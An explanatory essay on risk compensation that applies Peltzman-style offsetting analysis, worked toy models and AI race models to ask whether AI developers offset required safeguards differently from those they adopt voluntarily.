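# Do AI developers offset required safety measures differently from ones they choose?

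## What offsetting means and what changes when safety is required

Offsetting, or risk compensation, means taking more risk because a safety measure has made it less dangerous, which removes part of the protection. Hedlund, in a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, said that people "use up" the added safety by acting more riskily. The idea comes from road traffic. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks wrote that a driver with better brakes soon learns how quickly the car can stop and leaves only the same relative margin as before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past engineering disasters, applies the seat-belt version of the argument to the safety features of AI systems.

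Suppose an AI developer builds a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the filter works, the developer releases a stronger model several months sooner than it otherwise would have, and the public ends up less safe than it would have been with the filter alone. Would the developer act differently if a law had required the filter? A developer that never wanted the filter might take more risk because of the added safety, but so might one that built it specifically to release the stronger model.

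Something close to the second case happened in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had withheld a model called Mythos from the public as too dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced "swift progress" on those safeguards in late May. Twelve days later, the company launched Fable 5, a version for general use with filters on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic had set the condition itself. Economists first worked out the offsetting argument for drivers, whose seat belts the government required.

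### Peltzman's argument

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began requiring safety devices in cars. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib in 2023, lists a padded instrument panel, dual brakes, a windshield that is hard to penetrate, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, and a seat belt for everyone in the car. In 1975 another economist, Sam Peltzman, asked how drivers would respond to these devices.

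Peltzman's driver wants to stay alive but also wants what Peltzman called driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and general recklessness. Vrolix reconstructs the diagram, plotting driving intensity against the driver's probability of death. The driver chooses a point on a straight line from the origin, along which every extra unit of intensity adds the same amount of risk. The new devices make a crash less likely to kill, so the slope of the line changes and each unit of intensity adds less risk than before. A driver who kept driving exactly as before would get all the safety the engineers had calculated. But just as people usually buy more of a thing when its price drops, the driver speeds up, and settles at a point with more risk than the engineers had projected.

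This isn't irrational, and it doesn't necessarily leave the driver in more danger than before the devices were introduced. The driver may give up only a little of the added safety. Peltzman's theory doesn't specify how much. He estimated that the devices had brought no net fall in highway deaths. Robertson (1977) disputed this in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but much less than the devices' own effect.

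The driver in the diagram weighs only the driver's own death. A padded instrument panel doesn't protect a pedestrian, who still has to deal with the faster car, so the answer can depend on whose deaths one counts. This matters more for AI, because a developer that releases a dangerous model is mostly risking other people. The developer stands to lose money and reputation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) mentions social and regulatory backlash and economic cost. A filter makes risk-taking less damaging to the developer to the extent that it lowers these expected losses, which need not track the harm to everyone else.

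### The offset rate

Suppose that 100 people a year die on a country's roads, and that new devices cut the risk per unit of driving intensity by a fifth. If drivers change nothing, deaths fall to 80. This reduction of 20 is the expected gain, which is how much a measure would reduce harm if nobody changed their behaviour. If drivers instead raise their intensity by 6.25%, deaths fall only to 85, so the actual gain is 15. The change in behaviour has cancelled 5 of the expected gain of 20, so the offset rate is 25%.

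Offset rate = (expected gain − actual gain) ÷ expected gain

| Rise in driving intensity | Deaths | Actual gain | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0% |
| 6.25% | 85 | 15 | 25% (partial) |
| 25% | 100 | 0 | 100% (full) |
| 30% | 104 | −4 | 120% (more than full) |

Henderson compares offsetting to the law of demand, which implies that people buy more of something when its price falls, but not that they buy so much more that their total spending rises. In the table, deaths correspond to total spending, and deaths per unit of intensity correspond to price. If deaths per unit of intensity fall by 20%, full offsetting requires a 25% rise in intensity, and the theory gives no reason to expect exactly that.

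The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that the accident rate depends in the end only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept, and that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they feel matches that level. His theory implies an offset rate close to 100% for any measure that doesn't change the level of risk people accept, whereas Peltzman's theory allows any rate.

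Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, uses an equivalent formula, in which the actual safety change equals (1 + *f*) times the expected one. The offset rate is −*f*. Evans found rates that varied widely. In one test, drivers had to decide when to cross in front of an oncoming car. A car with stronger acceleration gave them an extra half second of safety margin, and they gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, which is an offset rate of 74%. The rate is above 100% when safety gets worse instead of better, as in an American study of painted pedestrian crossings, where cars struck about twice as many people, relative to the number crossing, as at unpainted ones. The rate is negative when a measure makes people more careful and the safety gain exceeds the forecast.

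Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation into the name of the thing observed. The objection is fair, since a measure can fall short of its expected gain even if nobody takes more risk. For example, if attackers learn to get round a misuse filter, the gain shrinks even though the developer has done nothing different. A shortfall counts as offsetting only if the measure caused the actor's own behaviour to change.

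The offset rate measures how much of the expected safety gain was lost, not whether people are better off overall. At a workshop where Peltzman presented the results, Henderson argued that driving more intensely is itself a benefit because it saves time. Getting a useful AI model earlier is a benefit too.

### Safety that would have come anyway

Peltzman identified a second loss, which doesn't depend on how people drive. Car buyers were already demanding safer cars, so some of the protection the law required would have arrived without it. Peltzman (2007), in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations*, argues both that regulation induces behaviour that works against its purpose and that unregulated progress often delivers the same benefits "though more slowly and quietly".

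The two are easy to confuse. In the earlier example, the devices should save 20 lives. If buyers would have demanded enough of them to save 8 without any law, the law adds only the other 12, and at an offset rate of 25% it saves 9. Anyone who compares those 9 with the engineers' 20 will find 55% of the promised benefit missing and may blame drivers for all of it, though drivers cancelled only a quarter of what the law added. With AI this error could be large, because most safeguards began as company policy. A law that orders developers to keep running filters they would have kept running anyway has an expected gain of zero.

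A required measure is one that the law compels, whether or not the actor would have adopted it anyway. A chosen measure is one that an actor adopts without legal compulsion, for any reason, including to avoid bad press or reassure a customer. A requirement is binding when it demands more than the actor would otherwise have done, and only a binding requirement can change behaviour directly. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) infers that the car rules were binding from how drivers responded. He reasons that since drivers do seem to have taken more risk, regulation had plausibly reduced the loss from an accident by more than market forces would have. The inference therefore depends on how strong the evidence of extra risk-taking is.

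A rule can also lose some of its benefit in two ways that are not in Peltzman's diagram. Displacement means moving risk from an activity that the rule covers or monitors to one that it does not. For example, a developer facing strict conditions on public releases might use a risky model for more work inside the company instead. Crowding out means dropping or weakening chosen measures because a required one now exists. A company that used to test each model for two months might cut that to the two weeks the statute requires. By definition, both effects happen only in response to a rule, so a comparison of required and chosen measures that counts them will tend to make requirements look worse, while one that ignores them will miss real harm.

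### What "required" bundles together

Peltzman's diagram does not distinguish required devices from chosen ones. The line rotates when the devices become, in Vrolix's words, "available or mandated", so a driver who chose to buy a padded instrument panel faces the same new price of driving intensity as a driver who had no say. The price argument alone therefore predicts the same offset rate for required and chosen measures. If the rates differ, the difference has to come from something else that changes when a law requires a measure, and at least three things do.

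Requiring a safety measure changes who adopts it. People who adopt a measure by choice differ from those who adopt it only because the law forces them to, and this difference, called selection, exists before the measure has any effect. Evans reports German insurance data in which cars with anti-lock brakes had higher crash rates than similar cars without them, possibly because riskier drivers had chosen to buy the brakes. If so, the crash rates are little evidence of how the brakes affected anyone's driving. Early adopters of an AI safeguard could likewise be the most cautious developers or the ones whose models most needed it.

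Offsetting may also depend on how people experience the measure. Few drivers know about the guard beams inside their car doors, and drivers can hardly respond to a device they don't know about. But they handle a seat belt on every trip, and Evans suggests that fastening it may remind them that crashes happen and so prompt more careful driving. People may take a government order as a warning, which would make them more careful, or as an assurance that somebody has dealt with the problem, which would make them less careful.

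Finally, a rule often constrains more than the safety measure it requires. A driver who must wear a seat belt and also faces a strictly enforced speed limit has little room to offset the belt's added safety by driving faster, even if they want to. A statute that requires a misuse filter might also require the developer to report incidents, or give an inspector the right to see how the company decides on a release. A low offset rate under such a law would be partly due to these other requirements.

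The cleanest comparison would be between the same actor taking the same measure when required to and when choosing to. Real comparisons rarely come close to this, and some measures are partly required and partly chosen. A company may adopt a safeguard voluntarily because it expects a law next year. Or a law may make a company keep its own promise, so that the company chooses the safeguard and the law makes it binding. The second arrangement suits a regulator who knows less than the industry does. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), which models AI development as a race, finds that punishing all risk-taking lowers social welfare when the risk is small and fast innovation is valuable, and that regulators would have trouble knowing in advance which kind of race they faced.

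### Two opposite predictions

One prediction is that people offset safety measures more when they didn't want them. In a 2016 interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman said that regulation forbids people to do what they would otherwise want to do but "doesn't take the basic incentive away". The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) argues that making cars safer than people want induces the offsetting. Drivers who freely chose their level of safety have no reason to offset it, but drivers whom the law has pushed past that level do, and can get back towards the old balance by driving faster. If this is right, the offset rate should rise as a rule becomes more binding, and developers should offset their own safeguards less than legally required ones.

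The opposite prediction is that willing actors offset more, because they adopted the measure in order to do more. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* observes that people adjust their use of a technology to how safe it is. For example, if nobody could build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would mostly not fly. By the same reasoning, making planes safer leads to more flying. The Fable 5 filters fit this reading. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that Anthropic tuned them to catch some harmless requests as well, and accepted that in order to release the model quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards as guiding the pace of model development. On this view, an unwilling adopter may have no plans that the measure would make possible, so it tolerates the measure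 and otherwise continues as before.

People also slow down when they have less protection. Henderson describes driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour and slowing to 55 while a daughter in the back seat had her belt off to reach a book. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up with development. A driver or developer who slows down when protection lags will probably speed up when it improves, and it would be odd to praise the first response and be shocked by the second.

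The offset rate is also hard to apply to developers who adopt safeguards willingly. Suppose Anthropic would not have released its Mythos-class models to the public without the filters. Holding its behaviour fixed then means no public release, and filters on an unreleased model prevent no public misuse. The expected gain is zero, so the rate is undefined. For a safeguard like this, we have to compare the risk from releasing the model with filters to the risk from not releasing it.

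## Why a single actor might offset a required measure more, or less, than a chosen one

Both predictions can be right about different actors, and a small model is enough to see why. Let v be the amount of some risky activity, such as how widely a developer deploys a powerful model. The activity is worth 10v − v²/2 to the actor. The first bit of activity is therefore worth 10 per unit, its value falls by 1 with every unit added, and beyond 10 units any more is worth nothing. Each unit also brings an expected loss of L, and a safeguard removes a share s of that loss. The actor picks v to maximise

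10v − v²/2 − L(1 − s)v

and keeps going until one more unit is worth no more than the loss it brings, which happens at v = 10 − L(1 − s). The actor's payoff at that point is v²/2.

L includes only the loss that the actor counts, which may leave out much of the harm to other people. Without the safeguard, the true harm is 4 per unit of activity, so the total harm is 4(1 − s)v once the safeguard's effect is included. The safeguard halves the loss (s = 0.5) and costs 10 to install, however much activity follows.

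Actor A counts the whole loss, so L = 4. A chooses 6 units of activity without the safeguard and 8 with it. The safeguard raises A's payoff from 18 to 32, and this gain of 14 exceeds the installation cost, so A adopts it voluntarily. Actor B counts only a quarter of the loss, so L = 1. B chooses 9 units without the safeguard and 9.5 with it. The safeguard raises B's payoff by only about 4.6, less than the installation cost, so B installs it only if the law requires it.

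| | A (L = 4) | B (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity before and after | 6 → 8 | 9 → 9.5 |
| Harm before | 24 | 36 |
| Harm if activity had not changed | 12 | 18 |
| Actual harm after | 16 | 19 |
| Offset rate | 33% | 6% |
| Gain before the cost of 10 | 14 | 4.6 |
| Adopts willingly | Yes | No |

The unwilling actor, B, offsets less than A. The prospect of loss was hardly holding B back, so halving the loss changes B's behavior little. In this model the offset rate is (1 − s)L ÷ (10 − L), which rises with L. Forcing B to adopt the measure cuts harm by 17, compared with 8 for A's voluntary adoption, although B remains the more harmful of the two.

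Legal compulsion by itself has no effect here, because the installation cost doesn't depend on v. Once the safeguard is in place, the actor's best choice is the same whether it adopted the safeguard willingly or was forced to. If a subsidy cut B's installation cost to 4, B would adopt by choice and still offset 6%. The difference between A and B comes entirely from selection. At a cost of 10, actors adopt willingly if they count a loss of about 2.45 or more per unit, and an actor exactly at that threshold offsets about 16%. If actors differ only in L, every willing adopter offsets at least that much and every forced one offsets less.

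### Why the actor refused

Actors can refuse a safeguard for reasons other than indifference to the loss. Suppose C is like A, except that its older systems make the safeguard cost 20 to install. The gain is still 14, so C refuses. If a law forces C to install it, C goes from 6 units to 8 and offsets 33%, as A does.

D also counts the whole loss and faces the usual cost of 10, but it values the activity less, at 7v − v²/2. D chooses 3 units and would gain only 8 from the safeguard, so it refuses too. Under a mandate, D moves to 5 units, and harm falls from 12 to 10 instead of to 6, an offset rate of 67%. D adds two units of activity, the same as A, but this cancels a larger share of the safeguard's benefit because D started with less harm to prevent.

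So the unwilling actor offsets less than A if it refused because it ignores the harm, the same amount if installation is too expensive, and more if it was doing little of the activity anyway. A regulator can't tell from the refusal alone which reason applies. The mandate achieves least with D, the actor doing little of the activity, which also needs it least.

An installation cost can also make an actor quit the activity altogether. If the activity were worth only 6v − v²/2 to an actor that counts the whole loss, the actor would earn 2 without the safeguard and lose 2 with it. Under a mandate it would quit, and its harm would fall from 8 to zero.

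### Safeguards that cost something with every use

Many safeguards also have running costs. Suppose the required safeguard costs B an extra 3 per unit of activity, perhaps because staff have to review each use. B's activity then falls from 9 units to 6.5, and harm falls to 13, compared with the 18 forecast if B's behaviour stayed the same. The offset rate is −28%. The safeguard saves B only 0.5 per unit in expected losses, so B reduces its activity if the running cost is above 0.5. A saves 2 per unit, so it would reduce its activity only if the running cost were above 2.

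Because the payoff in the model is v²/2, an actor gains from a safeguard only if it ends up doing more than before. An actor that adopts one purely for this gain will therefore increase its activity and offset part of the protection. An actor reduces its activity only if it adopted the safeguard under some other pressure, such as a law or a demand from a large customer.

The closest published parallel concerns energy. A more efficient refrigerator makes cooling cheaper, so people use more of it and lose part of the energy saving, an effect economists call rebound. *Costs of energy efficiency mandates can reverse the sign of rebound* (Fullerton and Ta, 2020) compares a free improvement in technology with a legal standard that makes people buy more efficiency than they want. The free improvement leaves people richer, while the standard leaves them poorer, so they buy less of everything, including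 energy. With plausible numbers in the paper's model, rebound was 12% after the free improvement and zero or slightly negative after a stricter standard. The paper concludes that US regulators, who assumed a rebound of 20% for fuel economy rules in 2018, had grossly overstated it.

These figures illustrate a theory and don't measure what any driver did. The mechanism also differs a little, because the cost reduces income in Fullerton and Ta's model and raises the price per unit in B's case. But they give a reason to expect the cost to matter more as rules get stricter. The engineering estimates they use put the cost of one more mile per gallon in a midsize car at $68 when the car already gets 36.5 miles per gallon, and at $153 when it gets 52.1.

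They also considered a free improvement that arrives when a costly standard is already in force. People then meet the standard more cheaply but don't buy more efficiency than it requires, so the improvement affects energy use only by letting them afford more of it. Similarly, a required safeguard that works better than expected because it is expensive to run will work less well once it gets cheaper. If the running cost of B's safeguard fell from 3 to 1, B would go back up from 6.5 units to 8.5, and harm would rise from 13 to 17 with the same safeguard in place.

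### When there is somewhere else to go

B slowed down because the model included no alternative activity. Now suppose there is a substitute that the rule doesn't cover. It is almost as useful, worth 1.5 less per unit, and does the same harm of 4 per unit, with no safeguard to reduce it. Before the rule, neither A nor B has reason to use it. After the rule, the covered activity costs B 3.5 per unit, made up of the running cost of 3 and a remaining loss of 0.5. The substitute costs B only 2.5 per unit, made up of a loss of 1 and the inconvenience of 1.5. B therefore switches entirely to the substitute and does 7.5 units of it.

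Total harm is then 30. The rule should have cut B's harm by 18 but has cut it by only 6, so B has cancelled two thirds of the expected gain, twice the share that A cancelled after choosing the safeguard. This is displacement, because B has only moved its activity and does less of it in total than before. If the substitute did 5 units of harm instead of 4, total harm would be 37.5, more than the 36 that B caused with no rule.

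A would react differently to the same rule. The covered activity would cost A 5 per unit and the substitute 5.5, because the substitute lacks the safeguard's protection, which A values. A would therefore keep doing the covered activity but cut back to 5 units. The safeguard is worth very little to B, which explains both of B's results: B offset very little when it had no substitute, and it switches before A would when it has one.

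B switches to a substitute only if the safeguard's running cost, minus the 0.5 per unit it saves, exceeds the inconvenience of switching, so a higher running cost leads B to accept less close substitutes. A safeguard with an installation cost but no running cost would displace nothing here. Substitutes can also be hard to spot in advance. For example, when electronic logs made it harder for American truck drivers to exceed their legal hours, drivers could still make up time by speeding. Rival developers could also change these results by making every delay more damaging, but a model of one actor leaves them out.

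### Softening accidents and preventing them

The model so far represents a safeguard only as a cut in expected loss. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, distinguish devices that make accidents less severe, such as airbags, from devices that make them less likely, such as better brakes. A plan for quickly withdrawing an AI model that people are misusing would make accidents less severe, and a misuse filter would make them less likely.

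A softening device always makes a self-interested driver less careful, because avoiding an accident is worth less when the accident does less damage. A preventing device can make the driver more or less careful, depending on whether it makes extra care more or less effective at preventing accidents. Rumble strips along the edge of a road wake a driver who drifts off it, so stopping for a rest has less benefit. Better brakes might make it more worthwhile to watch the road, since a driver who spots a hazard can now stop in time. When drivers respond by taking more care, the device reduces accidents by more than the engineers forecast.

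An actor that adopts a safeguard willingly doesn't always offset it. A did offset its safeguard earlier, because the safeguard worked equally well at every level of activity. Suppose instead that the safeguard consists of people reviewing suspicious requests, who fall behind as use grows, so they remove half the loss at 6 units of activity but only a third at 8. A still gains enough to adopt the safeguard willingly, but now stays at 6 units, and harm falls to 12 as forecast.

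Some road safety researchers expect the opposite pattern. Vrolix reports Elvik's (2004) hypothesis that drivers adapt more to measures that prevent accidents than to ones that reduce injuries. Vrolix also reports Lund and O'Neill's (1986) explanation that a driver feels better brakes immediately but usually gets no feedback from added crash protection. The two views differ mostly in what they assume drivers know. Hoy and Polborn assume that drivers know exactly what a device does, so an airbag would make them less careful, while a driver who never thinks about the airbag won't change. AI developers build and test many of their own safeguards, so the assumption of full knowledge fits them better than it fits most drivers.

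Harm to others also depends on whom the device protects. A's safeguard reduces the harm to everyone. If it reduced only A's own losses, as liability insurance does, A would still move from 6 units to 8, and harm to others would rise from 24 to 32. Hoy and Polborn conclude that people who choose their own softening devices buy too much protection, because they ignore the danger their reduced care creates for others. They argue that the government should tax such devices if it can't control how carefully people drive, and they question the common practice of making them mandatory. They would subsidize preventing devices that make care more effective and tax those that make it less effective.

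The same spillover determines whether offsetting leaves people worse off. Hoy and Polborn give the example of a treatment that reduces the loss from a disease from 10 to 9. In one case, a person's chance of falling ill depends only on their own precautions. People take fewer precautions, so the chance rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the expected loss rises from 2 to 2.7. The offset rate is 450%, yet everyone is better off because what they save on precautions outweighs the extra illness. In another case, a person's chance of falling ill depends mostly on what other people do. The chance rises from 0.1 to 0.13 and the offset rate is lower, at 270%, but everyone is worse off. AI developers are closer to the second case whenever most of the harm from their models would fall on other people.

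### Who buys each kind of device

*New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety* (Hoy, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models which drivers buy each kind of device when they are free to choose. Drivers in the model differ either in how burdensome they find careful driving or in how much they would lose in an accident.

Suppose first that some drivers dislike being careful more than others do, and that a device on sale makes accidents less harmful. Drivers who dislike being careful take less care, expect more accidents, and so are more likely to buy the device. Buyers will therefore have more accidents than other drivers even if the device changes nobody's driving. If the device instead prevents accidents, drivers who dislike being careful are more likely to buy it when it can replace care, and less likely when it works best alongside care.

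The predictions are weaker if drivers differ in how much they would lose in an accident. Someone with a lot to lose has more reason both to drive carefully and to buy an airbag, but each makes the other less necessary. Such a driver might buy the airbag and drive less carefully, or drive so carefully that the airbag isn't worth the money. The theory gives a clear answer only for devices that prevent accidents and make careful driving more effective. In that case, people with more to lose buy better devices and also drive more carefully, so the buyers have fewer accidents.

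Researchers can therefore learn little about offsetting by comparing the accident rates of buyers and non-buyers. Hoy and colleagues point out that a mandate removes this difficulty, because everyone has the device, not just those who chose to buy it. Researchers can then compare the same population before and after the mandate, though anything else that changed over that period will still affect the result. The result is also an average. If a law forced B and D to adopt the original safeguard, with no running cost, their combined harm would fall by 24 without offsetting and by 19 with it. The measured offset rate would be 21%, although B's rate is 6% and D's is 67%.

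Hoy and colleagues then studied insurance records from Taiwan for 2011 and 2012, with about 2.4 million observations of private cars from the four largest brands. They counted claims for injuries to third parties, since airbags would reduce injury claims for people inside the car however carefully the driver drove. Cars with airbags in the back as well as the front had fewer claims than other cars, and so did cars with better braking systems. If offsetting were the only effect, the cars with more airbags would have had more claims, so it looks as if more careful drivers had bought them. The theory predicts the opposite if buyers are mainly people who find care burdensome. The result fits better with drivers who differ in how much they fear an accident, as A and B do, although cars with better airbags may also differ in other ways.

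To separate behaviour from selection, they followed 17,002 owners who changed cars between the two years. Owners who moved to a car with poorer airbags were less likely to go from no claim to a claim, which fits the idea that people drive more carefully when they have less protection. But owners who moved to better airbags were not clearly more likely to do so. The first finding is also fragile, because only about 930 owners moved to poorer airbags, and at the average rate for the whole group about eleven of them would have had a new claim. Owners who moved to better brakes were somewhat more likely to see their claims fall, so they probably didn't offset all of the improvement.

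### Being forced past one's preferred level of safety

A common argument is that people offset more when a law pushes them past the level of safety they wanted. In *Myth Inflation*, Adams, a long-standing critic of seat-belt laws, quotes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's hostile summary of this view, which refers to people "forced to consume more safety than they voluntarily would".

The argument follows from Wilde's theory that people have a target level of risk. Someone who chooses to buy a safety device may have lowered their target, but someone who gets one because the law requires it still has their old target and will return to that level of risk.

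B is a good test of this. Before the safeguard, B felt a loss of 1 on each of 9 units, or 9 in total. The safeguard halves the loss per unit, so B would have to do 18 units to feel the same total. But B gains nothing from activity beyond 10 units, even if it is completely safe, so the last 8 units would add risk for no benefit. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the target level of risk itself depends on the advantages and disadvantages that people see in safe and unsafe behaviour. If so, B's target could fall once the safeguard is in place, but then the theory would no longer predict a full return to the old level of risk.

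An actor can only give up caution that it was exercising. A and B would each do 10 units if they expected no loss. A was holding back 4 of those units and B only 1. Even if B came to believe that the safeguard made the activity perfectly safe, it would do no more than 10 units, for an offset rate of 11%. The law requires much more safety than B would have chosen, but B barely reacts because most of the risk that the safeguard removed had never affected its behavior.

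The argument can also fail for an actor that feels the whole loss. Suppose A has adopted the original safeguard, and a law then requires a stricter version that removes three quarters of the loss instead of half. A increases its activity from 8 units to 9. Had its activity stayed the same, harm would have fallen from 16 to 8. Harm falls to 9 instead, so A offsets 12.5% of the extra safety that the law imposed, compared with 33% of the safety that it chose. The rate is lower because each extra unit of activity now does less harm. This result assumes that A adds the same amount of activity for each equal cut in the expected loss. If A became much more responsive as the loss shrank, it could offset a larger share of the required safety than of the chosen safety.

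An actor that willingly adopts a safeguard can still offset it. A was doing 6 units before it had the safeguard and now does 8, and that increase is the offsetting. The mistake in the common argument is to assume that A hasn't changed its behaviour, because it has no reason to go beyond 8 units and so looks content with its level of safety.

The argument still holds in some cases. D feels the full loss and was already safe because it did so little, and after a mandate it offsets two thirds of the expected gain. Resentment could have a similar effect, if being ordered to do something makes people want to take more risk, but the model doesn't include it.

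A mandate can also change what people believe. The psychologist Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix describes, argued that safety falls when people's feeling of safety grows more than their actual safety. If A believes, because the law backs the original safeguard, that it removes three quarters of the loss when it removes only half, A goes to 9 units instead of 8 and its offset rate rises from 33% to 50%. The same mistake raises B's offset rate only from 6% to 8%. But if B takes the law as a warning and starts to count a loss of 3 per unit instead of 1, it cuts its activity to 8.5 units, and harm falls to 17, slightly below the forecast.

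Vrolix sets out Hedlund's four conditions for offsetting: people must notice the measure, it must affect them, they must have a motive to change their behaviour, and they must be free to do so. A law can alter each condition, though whether the law requires the measure is not itself one of them. Legislators can most easily control the last condition, the freedom to change behaviour. If the law that requires the safeguard also stops A from going above its original 6 units, harm falls to 12 and the offset rate is zero, however much A wants to do more. B's activity would need a ceiling too, but a ceiling of 9 units would prevent only one unit of harm.

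## Models of AI developers racing under rules and under promises

Unlike actors A to D, AI developers have rivals, and a safeguard that makes risk-taking less dangerous for one developer often does the same for the others. Each developer then has to decide how much of the added safety to keep, knowing that a competitor may give some up to get ahead.

### A safety advance that every racer can use

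Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe modelled this decision in a 2022 working paper on what they call the safety-performance tradeoff. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that turned the model into a web app, introduces it by asking what went wrong in a hypothetical case. Researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values and tell every company and government about it, but the systems that companies deploy a few years later are as risky as before.

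In the model, a developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, which is worth more as long as no disaster happens. The discovery makes every level of capability safer. A developer could keep its planned capability and all the extra safety, or it could build a more capable system at the old level of risk. If it doesn't build the more capable system, a rival might. When all developers build more capable systems this way, the safety gain can disappear completely.

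A race between two identical developers, much simpler than the published model, is enough to produce this result. The developers choose performance levels p₁ and p₂, and developer 1 wins a prize with probability p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂). Each unit of performance adds k to the danger of a disaster that would destroy the prize for both. Developer 1 maximises its chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by its chance of winning:

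e^(−k(p₁ + p₂)) × p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂)

When the two developers are equally matched, each chooses p = 1 ÷ (2k). The total danger, k × 2p, is then 1 whatever the value of k, which means a 63% chance of disaster. If k is 0.1, each developer chooses 5 units. If a safety advance halves k, both go up to 10 units and the risk stays at 63%, whereas it would have fallen to 39% if both had stayed at 5. The offset rate is 100%, and the developers gain nothing, since each still has an even chance of winning.

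Actor A offset only a third of a safeguard that also halved the danger per unit, because each extra unit of activity was worth less to it than the last. In the race, the value of extra performance depends on how much the rival has, so when both expand, further performance remains just as valuable to each.

### Developers at the limit of performance

The result changes when developers are already building the most capable systems they can, a limit that Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Suppose this boundary is 12 units in the simple race, and compare the careful pair with a careless pair who believe the danger is a quarter of what it really is. The careless developers would each like to reach 20 units but can reach only 12.

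| Danger per unit (k) | Careful pair: performance each | Careful pair: risk | Careless pair: performance each | Careless pair: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 63% | 12 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 63% | 12 | 70% |
| 0.025 | 12 | 45% | 12 | 45% |

The careless pair can't offset anything, because they have no further performance to gain. The careful pair offset all of the first advance but only part of the second, which takes them to the boundary. Similarly, in the published model, small safety advances may not raise total safety, which starts to rise only once alignment is easy enough for developers to reach the boundary.

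When one careful developer races one careless one, with k at 0.1 for both, the careful developer chooses about 6.5 units, the careless one chooses 12, and the risk is 84%. The careful developer then adopts a safeguard that halves its own danger per unit. At unchanged speeds the risk would fall to 78%, but the careful developer speeds up to 10.6 units and the risk falls only to 82%, an offset rate of about two thirds. The careless developer has refused the safeguard, perhaps because installing it is expensive. When a law then forces it to install the safeguard, it stays at 12 units and the risk falls to 68%, with no offset.

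So a safeguard could work much better when it is mandated for reluctant developers than when willing developers adopt it, as it did with B in the single-actor model. But this depends on the reluctant developer being at its limit. A careful developer that refused the safeguard because of its cost would still offset it, as C did.

The boundary can also move, for example if a safety advance helps researchers develop more capable systems. The published model leaves this possibility out. Modeling Cooperation expects that even developers at the boundary would then offset some of the safety gain, though probably less than those far from it. In AI, the boundary may last only until the next generation of chips or training methods, so a mandate's safety gain could be complete at first and shrink later. In the published model, total risk can rise above its original level, but only under restrictive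 assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

In the published model, every developer gets the safety advance without giving anything up, and the advance is neither required nor chosen. We can therefore use the model to study a mandate only if we add a developer that would otherwise have refused the advance. The prediction is also hard to check, because outsiders can see when a developer releases an AI system and how capable it is, but can't easily see how much more capable the developer could have made it.

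### When the rival does the offsetting

In a race, one developer's safeguard may lead another developer to take more risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The paper examines which developer's computing power a government should subsidise to prevent a disaster. The obvious candidate is the developer that takes safety more seriously, which the paper defines as believing that safety is harder to achieve.

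A subsidy to the more careful developer usually helps if its competitor hardly worries about safety. A very large subsidy to any one developer also helps, because the others can no longer compete, which lets the favoured developer be careful. But a moderate subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often makes a disaster more likely, since the rival cuts back on safety to keep up. These patterns come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of values and have not been proved.

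A safeguard that a careful developer chooses could have the same effect if it lets that developer release sooner. The developer's record would look good while the extra risk appeared at a competitor. A rule that gives every developer the same safeguard avoids this reaction from competitors, though it doesn't stop them all from speeding up together.

### Imposing safety work on everyone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a requirement more directly. Three developers race from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each uses half its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. The chance of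 catastrophe is 75%, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

Gan then requires every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety. The developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers, and the risk falls to 53.6%. Gan's formula for safety learning implies that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if they had kept capability research at 50%, so they offset roughly a quarter of the expected reduction.

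This is close to what happens when safety research becomes more productive. If it becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, developers offset between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. The offset rate is about the same whether a government imposes the extra safety or researchers discover it, because neither changes what a developer gains by arriving first.

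For the same reason, Gan expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Turning it into law would make those duties binding but still let each company develop as fast as it liked. A shared limit on capability research is much more effective in the model. The limit that maximizes the three developers' joint profits reduces the risk to 6%. If only one developer adopts that limit, the others slow down somewhat and the risk falls to 57%.

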